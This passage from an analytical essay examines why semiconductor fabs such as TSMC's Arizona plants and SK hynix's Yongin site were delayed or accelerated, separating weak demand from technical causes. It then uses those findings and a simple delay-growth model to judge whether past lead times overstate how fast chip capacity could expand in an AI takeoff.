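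That matches the original target, which Fortune (2023) gave as late 2024, so the delay TSMC announced in 2023 never fully happened. TSMC may have solved its labour problem faster than expected or chosen a cautious date to avoid missing another one. It may also have counted a fairly small initial output as volume production. A list of delays compiled from 2023 announcements would still include this one.

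The project may have lost time even though it met its target. It took 42 to 44 months to go from the start of construction to volume production, compared with the two to three years that Wei gives for building a fab. The project's cleanroom is about twice the typical size, which explains some of the difference, and the shortage of installers probably explains more.

Weak demand probably added a few months at most to the Arizona delay, and possibly nothing. Stronger demand might have led TSMC to send more technicians from Taiwan, but Wennink noted that people sent to Arizona were unavailable elsewhere, and in a boom TSMC would have needed them for its Taiwanese fabs too.

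### The main cases compared

The table classifies each period of delay separately because the main cause often changed during a project. "Demand" includes a missing anchor customer. High confidence means several kinds of evidence agree and the owner's statements fit them. Medium means one cause is clearly more likely, but another may have added time. Low means the evidence would fit either cause. These are well-known cases, many chosen because the owner had slowed down, so they do not show what share of all fab delays comes from weak demand.

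| Fab and period | Main cause | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson, 2006–2009 | Demand | High | TI kept a finished shell empty, then equipped it in little over a year |
| Fab 42, 2014–2017 | Demand | High | Intel left the shell empty after PC sales fell |
| Fab 42, 2017–2020 | Technical | Medium | Intel was short of processors, but its process was late |
| Kaohsiung, from 2022 | Demand | High | TSMC postponed the 7-nanometre fab and kept to its other schedules |
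| M17, 2022–2026 | Demand | High | SK hynix postponed it as prices fell and approved it in a shortage |
| M15X, 2023–2024 | Demand | High | Work stopped and restarted with the market, while Samsung kept building |
| Kitakami building, 2023–2024 | Demand | Low | Kioxia had idle capacity, but an ordinary building delay would look the same |
| Kitakami tools, 2024–2025 | Demand | High | Kioxia tied its spending to the market |
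| Arizona, first fab, 2023–2024 | Technical | Medium | Work slowed during tool installation and improved before demand did |
| Taylor, 2024 to July 2025 | Demand | Medium | Samsung postponed tools for lack of customers, but poor yields had helped drive customers away |
| Taylor, since July 2025 | Technical | Medium | The schedule slipped again after Tesla had signed |
| Ohio, 2022–2024 | Both | Low | Work was far behind plan before Intel announced its slowest schedule |
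| Ohio, since February 2025 | Demand | High | Intel cited demand and reportedly had not ordered tools, though it was also short of cash |
| Magdeburg, 2023 to mid-2024 | Technical | Medium | Intel was waiting for subsidy approval and had soil to remove |
| Magdeburg, September 2024 to July 2025 | Demand | High | Intel paused its Polish project too, then cancelled both |
| Kumamoto, second fab, 2024–2025 | Both | Low | Traffic was a real obstacle, but TSMC may have been unsure what to make there |

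## How far schedules shorten when demand is strong

If owners chose many of these delays, they should have sped up when customers came back. The AI-driven shortage of 2025 and 2026 is a test of this. By the end of 2025, some memory chips cost more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026). SK hynix's customers were asking for multi-year contracts instead of the usual one-year ones. In July 2026, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, said SK hynix had announced it would double its capacity within five years and every customer still wanted more, according to fnnews' *Samsung says first fab at Yongin semiconductor plant to begin operations* (2026).

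Chipmakers responded with a series of pull-ins, replacing announced dates with earlier ones. Dates for fabs already under construction mostly moved up by months, while dates for some fabs not yet started moved up by years.

### TSMC's second fab in Arizona

TSMC (2022) announced that it had started work on a second Arizona fab and planned to produce 3-nanometre chips there in 2026. In January 2024 it moved that date to 2027 or 2028. In July 2025 Wei said TSMC was trying to bring volume production forward "by several quarters" because of interest from American customers, according to Axios' *TSMC speeds up chip factory expansion in Phoenix*. Six months later he gave a new date of the second half of 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) put the previous date at 2028. TSMC has since narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027, and EconoTimes' *TSMC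 Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) still gave that date in December.

TSMC has therefore shortened its schedule by three to 17 months, depending on when in 2028 it had planned to start production. Even so, production will start at least six months later than TSMC planned in 2022, and at least 55 months after construction began. The first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months, despite a shortage of installers. Strong demand recovered only part of the delay because much of the slow period had already passed when TSMC decided to speed up.

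The building also stood without machines during the shortage. TSMC finished the structure in 2025 (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*) but did not plan to move in tools until the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC is unlikely to have wanted that gap of at least nine months. It probably spent some of the time installing the cleanroom, pipes and wiring, which a finished structure can still lack. It may also have ordered its tools for an opening in 2028 and been unable to get them much sooner. If so, a delay it chose in 2024 was still slowing the fab in 2026, when the reason for the delay had gone.

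TSMC's remaining schedule is tight, with roughly nine to 12 months from the first tools to volume production, compared with about 13 in Kaohsiung. The company has been making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2022, whereas the Kaohsiung plant had to start up a new process.

### Memory makers in Yongin and Pyeongtaek

SK hynix and Samsung are each developing a group of fabs in Yongin, south of Seoul. SK hynix plans four fabs there. It meant to open the first fab's first cleanroom in May 2027, but in January 2026 it moved the opening up to February 2027.

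A month later SK hynix committed 21.6 trillion won, about $15 billion, to finishing the first fab's buildings and adding five more cleanrooms by the end of 2030. The sum does not include installing equipment. Building cleanrooms goes further than putting up a shell early, so SK hynix must have been fairly confident that it would fill them.

The company brought forward the target completion date of its fourth Yongin fab by much more, from 2045 to 2033, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Starts Yongin Y1 Equipment Orders* (2026).

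Samsung plans six fabs at its own Yongin site. It has moved the opening of the first from 2030 or 2031 to 2029, fnnews reported. Samsung is also trying to complete the last in 2040 instead of 2047, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026).

Samsung has four fabs at Pyeongtaek and is building two more, known together as P5. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a summary of Korean press reports, says Samsung moved groundbreaking for the second P5 fab from early 2027 to July 2026. Samsung designed this fab as a copy of the first so that customers would not have to qualify it separately, which should save time after the tools are installed. The second fab would start operating in 2029 at the earliest and possibly in 2030. It is unclear whether that start date has moved up as much as the groundbreaking.

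| Project and milestone | Stage when the date moved | Old date | New date | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, first Yongin cleanroom opens | Under construction | May 2027 | February 2027 | 3 months |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab, volume production | Building nearly or fully complete | 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 | 3–17 months |
| Samsung, second P5 fab, groundbreaking | Not started | Early 2027 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
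| Samsung, first Yongin fab opens | Not started | 2030–2031 | 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Samsung, sixth Yongin fab complete | Not started | 2047 | 2040 | 7 years |
| SK hynix, fourth Yongin fab complete | Not started | 2045 | 2033 | 12 years |

### Waiting time and building time

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a project with 16 months left cannot be shortened by years. But the cuts also differ as a share of the time left. In January 2026, SK hynix cut three of the 16 months left on its first Yongin cleanroom, or 19 percent. In the middle of the year, it cut the time until its fourth Yongin fab from about 19 years to seven, a 63 percent reduction.

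SK hynix had presumably planned to add the four fabs one at a time as the market grew. Since no fab takes 19 years to build, the company would have spent most of that time waiting for demand, and it could skip the wait when demand arrived early. The second P5 fab gained only about six months because Samsung had already planned to start it within a year.

Construction times have hardly shortened. In August 2026, when SK hynix had strong reasons to build quickly, its board approved two more fabs, M17 in Cheongju and the second fab in Yongin. The table compares their schedules with that of the first Yongin fab.

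| SK hynix fab | Construction starts | First cleanroom ready | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongin, first | March 2025 | February 2027 | 23 months |
| M17 | February 2027 | December 2028 | 22 months |
| Yongin, second | July 2027 | June 2029 | 23 months |

M15X took about 24 months, excluding its pause. SK hynix's schedule for M17 is only one month shorter than for the second Yongin fab, even though M17 will have just 60 percent of the floor area. This suggests that the order in which work must be done affects the schedule more than the amount of work does. If so, adding crews would save less time than an owner might hope.

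A three-month pull-in is therefore weak evidence about how long low demand delayed earlier fabs. SK hynix was probably already building the first Yongin fab at close to full speed, so it could not go much faster. An owner that has paused a site can shorten its schedule far more by restarting work.

One TSMC plan appears much faster. In October 2026 the company said it would add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and start volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to 张. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, whereas Wei allows two to three years for building a fab. TSMC may have begun work on the site earlier or had a building available. It also benefits from experienced local contractors and a process it already runs. Wei said that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, so it would probably not be adding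 this fab without the shortage.

Strong demand did not bring every date forward. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab, which had started late, was due by the end of 2027, but in October the company expected volume production in 2028.

### Which of the earlier dates companies have met

Most of these accelerated schedules are still plans. The clearest completed example is M15X, where SK hynix opened the second cleanroom about two months early.

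TSMC has met the latest interim date for its second Arizona fab. In January 2026 it said it would move in tools that year, and it was doing so by October. By July, SK hynix had begun ordering tools for its first Yongin fab, enough for about 20,000 wafers a month, and installation is due to pick up in March and April 2027. These orders are better evidence than a new date in a press release, because backing out of them would be expensive.

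The Korean magazine Sisa Journal, cited by TrendForce, reported in August that Samsung's first P5 fab at Pyeongtaek was about six months ahead of schedule, with its exterior complete. But Samsung was still preparing to start the second P5 fab, so it seems to have missed the July groundbreaking or, at best, to have done only early site work.

The most distant dates are the least certain. The South Korean government announced the seven-year and 12-year pull-ins at a briefing on its "mega projects" on 29 June 2026. A government promoting a national investment plan has reason to favour ambitious dates, and nobody can check these until the 2030s. Most of the fabs are still only plans, so the companies could also return to a slower schedule at little cost if the market weakened.

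Samsung's 2029 date for Yongin is nearer but also uncertain. The Next Web's *Samsung pulls its first Yongin chip plant forward to 2029* attributed the date to unnamed industry sources and noted that neither Samsung nor the industry ministry had confirmed it. A 2029 start would leave Samsung about two years from its planned groundbreaking in 2027, roughly what construction alone usually takes, according to fnnews.

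Market demand was not the only pressure on these companies. Sisa Journal reported that Samsung had planned to build the two P5 fabs one after the other, but decided to build them in parallel after the government asked it to. The government's reasons included competition with other countries, but Samsung would have been less likely to agree if it had expected to lose money on the second fab.

### Demand and practice

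A company may also build faster because it has gained experience. TSMC's building time in the United States has fallen from about three years for the first Arizona fab to between one and a half and two years, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). The newspaper attributed this to TSMC and its suppliers becoming familiar with local rules and better at managing projects there.

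TSMC could have learned much of this in a weak market, provided it kept building. Work at its first Arizona fab improved during 2023, while sales were still falling. But a company with few orders has little reason to start the next fab, so its crews get less practice. Revenue from strong demand also directly funded some of the improvement. TSMC planned to send more people from Taiwan to work on the cleanroom and the mechanical and electrical systems. Investors cited by Commercial Times saw this as the main reason for the shorter schedules.

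The three months that SK hynix cut from its Yongin schedule have a similar mix of causes. The company said it wanted to open early because of demand, and that efficient management of the site made this possible. Demand would not have been enough if the builders had been running late, but without the shortage, SK hynix might have used their progress to save on overtime instead of opening sooner.

TSMC's American building time has probably not fallen as much as those figures suggest. According to the same TrendForce article, overseas builds used to take about six quarters and now take four or five, a reduction of three to six months rather than a year or more. The two sets of figures must cover different parts of the work.

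Individual milestone dates show less improvement. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in April 2025 and plans to move in tools in September 2027, 29 months later. At the first Arizona fab, TSMC was already installing tools in July 2023, 27 months after construction began. If the third fab reaches volume production 13 months after tools move in, as Kaohsiung did, the project will take 42 months, about as long as the first fab took.

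The third fab will make 2-nanometre and later chips, so it is not a repeat of the first. TSMC may still bring its dates forward, though it officially promises only volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC could have saved the reported year or more on the main construction work, but so far there is no evidence in the schedule from groundbreaking to tool installation that it can complete a whole fab in Arizona faster than before.

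### What still held companies back

TSMC was not short of money. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in about $29 billion in cash, roughly twice the $13.8 billion it spent on capital investment, and it ended the quarter with $126 billion in cash and securities. SK hynix raised about 40 trillion won from its New York listing, partly to fund the first Yongin fab.

TSMC could therefore have afforded to spend much more. It probably held back partly out of caution, since Wei was still unsure whether demand might dip before 2029. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, it announced no production date. The company kept some freedom to slow down even in the strongest market in its history, so its schedules in 2026 may still be longer than the technical minimum.

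Huang said in July that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. But the company may be able to carry out those plans and still fall far short of demand, because a company plans its expansion around what its suppliers can deliver and its builders can finish. On the same call, Wei described a very large gap between demand and supply.

Seven weeks later, another TSMC executive, senior vice president Jeffrey Hou, gave a much less positive account at the SEMICON Taiwan conference. He said the company was building nearly 20 fabs at once, four to five times its usual number, and that suppliers were falling behind because they lacked workers and tools. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) summarises his speech from a Taiwanese news report. Huang was speaking to investors, while Hou was at an industry event and wanted closer cooperation from suppliers, so each had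 a reason to emphasise different things.

#### Tools

Hou said that by early 2026, TSMC's forecast of the tools it would need that year had risen to 1.5 times its estimate from the end of 2025. By July it was 1.9 times that estimate. Such a large increase in about seven months leaves toolmakers little time to prepare.

TSMC's capital budget rose much less than the forecast. The middle of its range rose 15 percent, from $54 billion to $62 billion, and TSMC left it there in October. The gap may exist because many of the extra machines will arrive after 2026, or because the forecast covers something narrower than total spending. TSMC's quarterly spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third. Huang was calling the supply of tools tight by then, but quarterly spending also varies for ordinary reasons, so the drop doesn't prove that TSMC was waiting for deliveries.

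Toolmakers cannot expand quickly either. On TSMC's July call, an analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced plans to increase its capacity to make extreme-ultraviolet machines, but for 2028. Like fab owners, ASML would be left with idle factories if its customers cut their orders. AsiaAI.FYI warned that chipmakers might be ordering more than they need to secure a place in the queue. If so, the shortage is smaller than it looks, and toolmakers have good reason to be wary of expanding to meet every order.

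#### Cleanroom space and workers

Even with tools on order, a chipmaker needs a finished cleanroom before it can install them. SK hynix had customers, money and tool orders for Yongin by July 2026, but it could not begin the main installation until after the first cleanroom opened in February 2027. It expected to start building the next two cleanrooms there in the second half of 2026.

TSMC was looking for space outside its own sites. Wei said in October that the company was talking to Musk's Terafab project about using some of the project's planned capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the fab. TSMC had also sent a team to assess sites in Texas. The discussions were at an early stage, but TSMC would have had less reason to hold them if it had enough cleanrooms of its own.

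Chipmakers can add 3-nanometre wafers sooner by converting 5-nanometre tools and raising the productivity of existing fabs than by building a new fab. But the converted tools no longer make 5-nanometre chips, which customers also want.

The shortage of workers is harder to measure. TSMC planned to move people to Arizona while the 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants it was building in Taiwan also needed them. Higher pay can attract electricians and pipefitters from other kinds of construction, but people who know how to fit out a cleanroom take longer to train. A chipmaker that hires them from another may speed up its own fab without increasing the total built.

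#### Power, land and permits

Much of the schedule for Samsung's Yongin site depends on work that Samsung does not control. According to fnnews, the site can open in 2029 only if the authorities settle compensation for the land, work on a 3-gigawatt gas-fired power plant starts early, and electricity and water are connected sooner. Samsung could finish the building on time but have too little electricity to run it. The Next Web noted that transmission lines had delayed South Korean chip sites before, and that no one had confirmed that power could also reach Yongin one or two years earlier.

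Electricity is a concern in Taiwan too. When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether power would limit AI's growth, TSMC's managers said they worried first about Taiwan's own supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language transcript and summary of the earnings call. They said the large cloud companies had planned their power five or six years ahead, and that the main bottleneck was TSMC's supply of wafers.

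TSMC had to wait for permits in Arizona, and it started building its third fab there within hours of receiving one, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. That suggests crews were ready and the permit was the last obstacle, though TSMC may have timed its preparations to match it. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for a fourth fab and its first packaging plant in Arizona. By July it was preparing the site for the fourth fab, so any wait for that permit in 2026 probably lasted only months.

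Governments can loosen some of these limits when they want more fabs. South Korea now lets companies in strategic industries build up to 1.4 times the usual floor area on industrial land, and SK hynix used the change to enlarge the cleanrooms at Yongin. The rule lets companies add production space without buying and preparing another site, but it does not speed up construction.

#### Packaging

More wafers do not always mean more AI processors, because the chips still need advanced packaging. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he would welcome other companies taking some of the work. TSMC had also been short of packaging capacity in 2023, but it did not begin early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona until 2026.

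## Whether past lead times overstate those of an AI takeoff

Past lead times might overstate how long new fabs would take in a takeoff, because they include months or years in which owners were waiting for the market to recover or for a customer to commit. Owners would have no reason to wait if every chip would sell at a good price. Even in the shortage of 2026, chipmakers kept some freedom to slow down, but a takeoff would raise demand much further.

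The size of the overstatement depends on how much waiting the forecaster's figures include, which varies a great deal. It also depends on what would run short if every company hurried at once, and on whether fab owners would recognise a takeoff early enough to act on it.

### How forecasts treat fab lead times

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives one of the longer estimates of the lead time for a new leading-edge fab, at four to five years. This period starts when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for the fab, and ends somewhere between the first chips and full output. For construction alone, Epoch AI cites about three years for TSMC in Arizona and an average of about 2.5 years for American fabs between 2010 and 2020. Permits and other preparation make up the rest.

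Epoch AI did not subtract pacing from either construction figure. The Arizona figure probably includes little of it, because the first fab's delay was mainly technical. The American average, which matches VerWey's 918 days for 22 fabs, is more doubtful. If 21 fabs averaged about 805 days, adding one like Intel's Fab 42, counted at nine years, would raise the average to 918.

Epoch AI also expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, waiting after each step to see whether it paid off. Each step takes longer than the last, so the forecast puts a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips around 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends would suggest. The forecast may count delays from doubt about demand twice, once in the waits between steps and again in the lead times of fabs whose owners were also waiting.

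The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years for building a fab, also without separating the delays that owners chose. But its main conclusion depends little on that figure. It projects that chip production will support current growth in the largest AI models until 2030 if investment continues, partly because leading AI companies can take a bigger share of existing chips.

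A series of essays on how fast a fully automated economy could grow assumes much shorter construction times. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* says most factories take one to two years to build, but puts current best practice at about six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days. It finds that the economy could double in about a year, in line with a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

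*The AI industrial explosion part 3* assigns each industry its own lag in an economy run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can. It removes all the time spent on regulation and assumes that robot crews match the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. It also adds a commissioning lag for fabs, because their yields take time to rise.

This method removes nearly all pacing, since the fastest projects usually belong to owners in a hurry. It also removes order backlogs. A buyer may wait years for a power transformer that takes three months to make, and the essay includes only the three months. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for an economy in which every industry already grows at the same rate, because no queue would form. But according to the series, the transition to such an economy would take several years, during which chipmakers would still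 be queuing for tools.

The argument about demand delays is therefore a fair criticism of Epoch AI's construction figures, but the essays already correct for these delays and may overcorrect.

### What an owner in a hurry could save

Owners often do the work in sequence because it limits what they can lose. Suppose a fab takes 24 months to build, as M15X did (not counting its pause), and another 13 months to go from first tools to volume production, as Kaohsiung did. Epoch AI puts the delivery time for chipmaking equipment at 12 to 18 months. If the owner waits until the building is finished to order tools, and they take 15 months to arrive, the project takes 52 months. Ordering them in month nine cuts that to 37 months, because they arrive just as the building is finished.

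The faster owner risks having $15 billion of tools sit in storage if the building runs six months late, which at 10 percent a year would cost $750 million in lost returns. Accepting that risk would be foolish without customers, but an owner certain of its sales would usually accept it. Such an owner could also apply for permits before raising the money.

Few owners have had reason to spend heavily on speed. A fab with $10 billion in annual sales loses about $830 million for each month it opens late, if it never recovers those sales. Its owner could then spend an extra $5 billion, about as much as the building costs, to open six months sooner and still break even. But in a slump, opening six months late might cost the owner almost nothing.

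In other industries, typical building times can be far longer than the minimum. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI gives two years as typical for a project of that size. But a data centre is much simpler than a fab, and xAI could fill it with chips that Nvidia was already selling. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. SK hynix's new cleanrooms still take 22 or 23 months during a severe shortage, which suggests that it may not save much.

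A takeoff might also speed up fab construction by supplying better engineers and eventually robots. This would reduce the minimum time technically needed, even for fabs whose owners never waited for customers or a market recovery, so a forecaster should estimate this effect separately from any time saved by not waiting.

So far AI has brought only small gains inside fabs. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry analysis that found AI raised the throughput of some fab equipment by about 3 to 5 percent. The paper also points out that faster chip design does not speed up manufacturing by the same amount. A wafer takes about 12 weeks to pass through a fab, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 industry account.

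Part 3 of the essay series assumes that AGI could cut commissioning to roughly a third of its present length in heavy industries, including chipmaking. No company has shown this is possible at a fab. A wafer takes weeks or months to pass through a fab, so even very capable engineers would have to wait that long to see the full effect of a change.

### What runs short when everyone builds

Some past lead times include almost no waiting for demand. Wei's figure of two to three years came from a company that was turning customers away, and the very large Taiwanese fab that Exyte gives as an example took about 20 months. A forecaster who starts from these figures therefore has little demand delay to subtract. Lead times could even rise in a takeoff, because experienced crews helped build those fabs and a worldwide building boom would leave fewer such crews for each project.

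Han (2026), in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*, reported an estimate by Terry Tsao of SEMI that companies had nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030. A takeoff would presumably add many more. One chipmaker can build fabs faster by outbidding a rival for tools or hiring its electricians, but this slows the rival, so the industry as a whole speeds up only when there are more tools and electricians.

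Extreme-ultraviolet machines are probably the hardest to add. In the 2026 interview *Dylan Patel*, Patel named ASML as the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030. Kandek's (2026) notes on the interview give the figures behind that claim. About 300 of the machines are in use. ASML ships about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 a year by 2030. It takes about 3.5 machines to produce enough of Nvidia's Rubin processors each year to draw one gigawatt of power.

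If ASML's shipments rise evenly from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030, it will ship 425 in those five years. The number in use would grow 19 percent a year, to about 725. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce roughly 200 gigawatts' worth a year. Companies that built fabs faster than this would have empty cleanrooms, unless they found ways to get more wafers out of each machine.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI engineers could not quickly remove this limit, because ASML relies on specialised suppliers with limits of their own and on slow precision work such as grinding optics. The essay does not assume that humanoid robots are available. They might relieve some of the labour shortage, but ASML would still need the optics.

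### Toolmakers also wait for demand

ASML limits its output partly because it and its suppliers are as wary of idle factories as fab owners are. Some of the delay that looks technical to a fab owner therefore comes from uncertain demand further up the supply chain. This strengthens the case that past lead times overstate those of an AI takeoff, since toolmakers certain of their sales would expand too.

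But the benefit would come slowly, because suppliers have to expand before their customers can. ASML's latest expansion, announced in July 2026, is planned for 2028. If a fab received one of the additional machines in mid-2028 and took 13 months to reach volume production, it would open in the second half of 2029, three years after the announcement. The wait would be longer if ASML's suppliers needed new factories first. A chipmaker already in the queue can open a fab sooner, but only by using a machine that ASML was planning to make anyway.

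Packaging has expanded much faster. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI processors, at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025 it was 65,000 to 75,000, almost five times as much. TSMC more than doubled this capacity in 2024, although its total capital spending fell that year, and nearly doubled it again in 2025, when spending rose. Packaging, testing and mask-making together take only 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's 2026 budget, so misjudging packaging demand costs the company less than misjudging demand for fabs. This expansion suggests that chipmakers can grow very quickly where demand is clear and the equipment is easier to obtain.

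AI companies can also get more chips without waiting for new fabs. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips, which do the computing. In a takeoff, they could outbid phone and computer makers for the fab capacity behind the rest. A fab already running the right process can switch to another customer's finished design in months.

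Memory would then run short before logic. By Kandek's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin processors needs about 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. For forecasting the first year or two of a takeoff, accurate estimates of lead times for memory fabs would therefore matter more than estimates for new logic fabs like TSMC's.

### Projects missing from the record

Averages such as VerWey's cover only fabs that reached production. They will never include Intel's Magdeburg project, and they cannot include its Ohio fab before 2030. Weak demand was the main cause of the longest delays at both sites, so these averages include less time spent waiting for demand than a list of well-known delays would suggest.

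Companies also abandon projects for technical reasons, and leaving those projects out of the data makes fabs look easier to build than they are. Suppose ten companies start fabs. Eight finish in 30 months. The other two give up after finding problems with the ground or the power supply that would have stretched their projects to 60 months. The recorded average is 30 months, but it would have been 36 if all ten had finished.

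In a takeoff, owners would have more reason to persist with difficult sites, especially once the best ones were taken. Even if builders worked 10 percent faster everywhere, the ten fabs in the example would take about 32 months on average, longer than the recorded average. Building on difficult sites could therefore cancel part of the time saved by removing demand delays, though no available data show how much.

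### Whether owners would believe in a takeoff

An owner decides whether to build a fab based on the demand it expects several years later. Fabs can therefore remain unbuilt even while actual demand rises sharply, if owners do not expect the rise to last.

Investment in chip production may already have lagged behind AI demand once. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, cloud companies greatly increased their spending on AI, but TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, blames this drop for the later shortage and calls TSMC a brake on the growth of AI. By then, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all told investors that demand for their AI services exceeded supply.

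Stratechery's account leaves out the slump, which gave TSMC good reason to be cautious in 2023. But a chipmaker could have similar reasons early in a takeoff. AI would probably still be only part of the company's business, and demand in the rest might be weak, as it was for consumer electronics in 2026.

Long lead times make forecasting errors much worse when demand is growing quickly. Suppose demand doubles every year, while owners expect it to grow 25 percent a year. If fabs take three years to build, owners will plan for about twice today's demand, but actual demand will be eight times today's. If fabs take five years, owners will plan for three times today's demand, and actual demand will be 32 times today's. Owners would raise their forecasts as orders came in, but the extra fabs would open years later.

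The more a fab's output would be worth under high demand, the less certain its owner needs to be of that demand before equipping it. In the earlier example, which assumed output worth $35 billion, an owner should equip its fab at once only if it puts the chance of high demand above 79 percent. If high demand made the output worth $100 billion, the threshold would fall to about 48 percent. An owner who saw a 20 percent chance of a takeoff would still hold off ordering the tools.

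Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution has shifted the risk to its customers, who lose sales when they cannot get chips. TSMC has little reason to take that risk back unless it fears losing business to a competitor. Customers could also pay for capacity in advance, and AI companies that expected a takeoff would have the strongest reason to do so. The speed of fab owners' response would then depend more on how much money those customers could raise than on whether the owners themselves expected a takeoff.

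Some people doubt that demand could grow so fast. In a discussion below part 1 of the essay series, one reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. Others replied that governments and companies might compete in arms races, or that automated factories could keep expanding without selling much to consumers. Demand for chips would depend on what people or governments would do with more computing power, and on whether they could supply it with electricity. A shortage of power would leave chips in storage, and a chipmaker that expected this would be right to slow down.

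### What a shorter lead time is worth

A simple model shows how much lead times would matter if earnings from existing fabs paid for new ones. Let K(t) be the world's fab capacity at time t. Every year, owners order new capacity equal to s times what they have. If s is 1, each fab earns enough in a year to pay for another like it, and its owner spends it all on new capacity. New capacity opens L years after the order. Wear and obsolescence remove capacity at a rate d, so a d of 0.1 is a loss of roughly 10 percent a year.

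The capacity opening today is what owners ordered L years ago, when they had K(t − L). Capacity therefore changes at the rate

K′(t) = s·K(t − L) − d·K(t).

If capacity grows steadily at a rate g, then K(t) is proportional to e^(gt). Its rate of change is g·K(t), and L years ago it was K(t)·e^(−gL). Putting both into the equation and dividing by K(t) gives

g + d = s·e^(−gL).

The left side is the new capacity needed each year, as a share of today's capacity, to grow at rate g and replace what wears out. The right side is the new capacity that past orders deliver, measured the same way. The faster the industry grows, the smaller it was when it placed those orders, which limits how fast it can grow.

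This is a small variation on existing work. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a model by Bambi (2008) in which capital also becomes productive only after a fixed delay. Part 3 of the essay series uses the same formula without wear.

With s at 1 and d at 0.1 a year, lead times of five, three and two years give growth rates of about 22, 30 and 37 percent. These rates compound continuously, so at 22 percent, capacity is about 25 percent higher after a year. The table also gives results for lower and higher reinvestment, with doubling times in brackets.

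| Reinvestment (s) | Lead time of 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% (7.6 years) | 11% (6.1 years) | 13% (5.3 years) |
| 1 | 22% (3.1 years) | 30% (2.3 years) | 37% (1.9 years) |
| 3 | 37% (1.9 years) | 52% (1.3 years) | 68% (1.0 year) |

After ten years of such growth with s at 1, capacity would be about 9, 21 or 42 times as large, depending on the lead time. A forecaster who used five years when three was correct would predict less than half of the actual capacity.

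Reinvestment matters about as much as lead time. With a five-year lead time, raising s from 1 to 3 increases growth to 37 percent, the same as cutting the lead time to two years. Cautious owners reduce growth by building more slowly and ordering less. Capacity would double every 4.8 years if they reinvested half as much as they could with a five-year lead time, but every 2.3 years if they reinvested as much as they could with a three-year lead time. Correcting only the lead time would miss a large part of that difference.

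An s of 1 is also a demanding assumption. If a fab costs $20 billion and makes 300,000 wafers a year, its owner would have to reinvest about $67,000 for every wafer. At $20,000 a wafer, s is only 0.3. Chipmakers could reach 1 by raising prices steeply or using money from investors and customers, all of which are more likely in a takeoff than in an ordinary boom. But prices would tend to fall as capacity grew, lowering s again.

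### What the model leaves out

The model does not include toolmakers. On the figures from Kandek's notes, the number of extreme-ultraviolet machines would grow by about 19 percent a year until 2030, slower than the 25 percent the model gives even with a five-year lead time and an s of 1. Companies that cut their lead times to two years would gain little leading-edge capacity until ASML expanded further.

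The model also treats L as a single fixed delay, although a fab's owner spends the money over several years. Part 1 of the essay series puts the effective lag at about half the construction time, because the last materials arrive just before a factory opens. A fab's spending comes even later. Suppose a fab takes 37 months to reach volume production, and its owner spends a quarter of the money evenly over the first 24 months and the other three quarters on tools 13 months before volume production. The average dollar is then spent only about 16 months before volume production. But the toolmaker has to commit labour and materials earlier, so the delay for the whole supply chain is longer.

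Delays also differ between projects. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assumes a range of delays, with some investment becoming productive almost at once and some much later. Applying that pattern here, with s at 1 and average delays of five, three and two years, gives growth of 30, 37 and 43 percent. Growth is faster than with a fixed delay, and shortening the average delay affects it less. The pattern may suit an industry that upgrades existing fabs as well as building new ones, although no new fab opens almost at once. Epoch AI says upgrades take about two years.

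Wafer capacity is also a poor measure of computing power, because better chip designs get more computing from each wafer. AI might improve those designs quickly in a takeoff. Computing power could then grow much faster than the model's figures, and fab lead times would limit only part of that growth.

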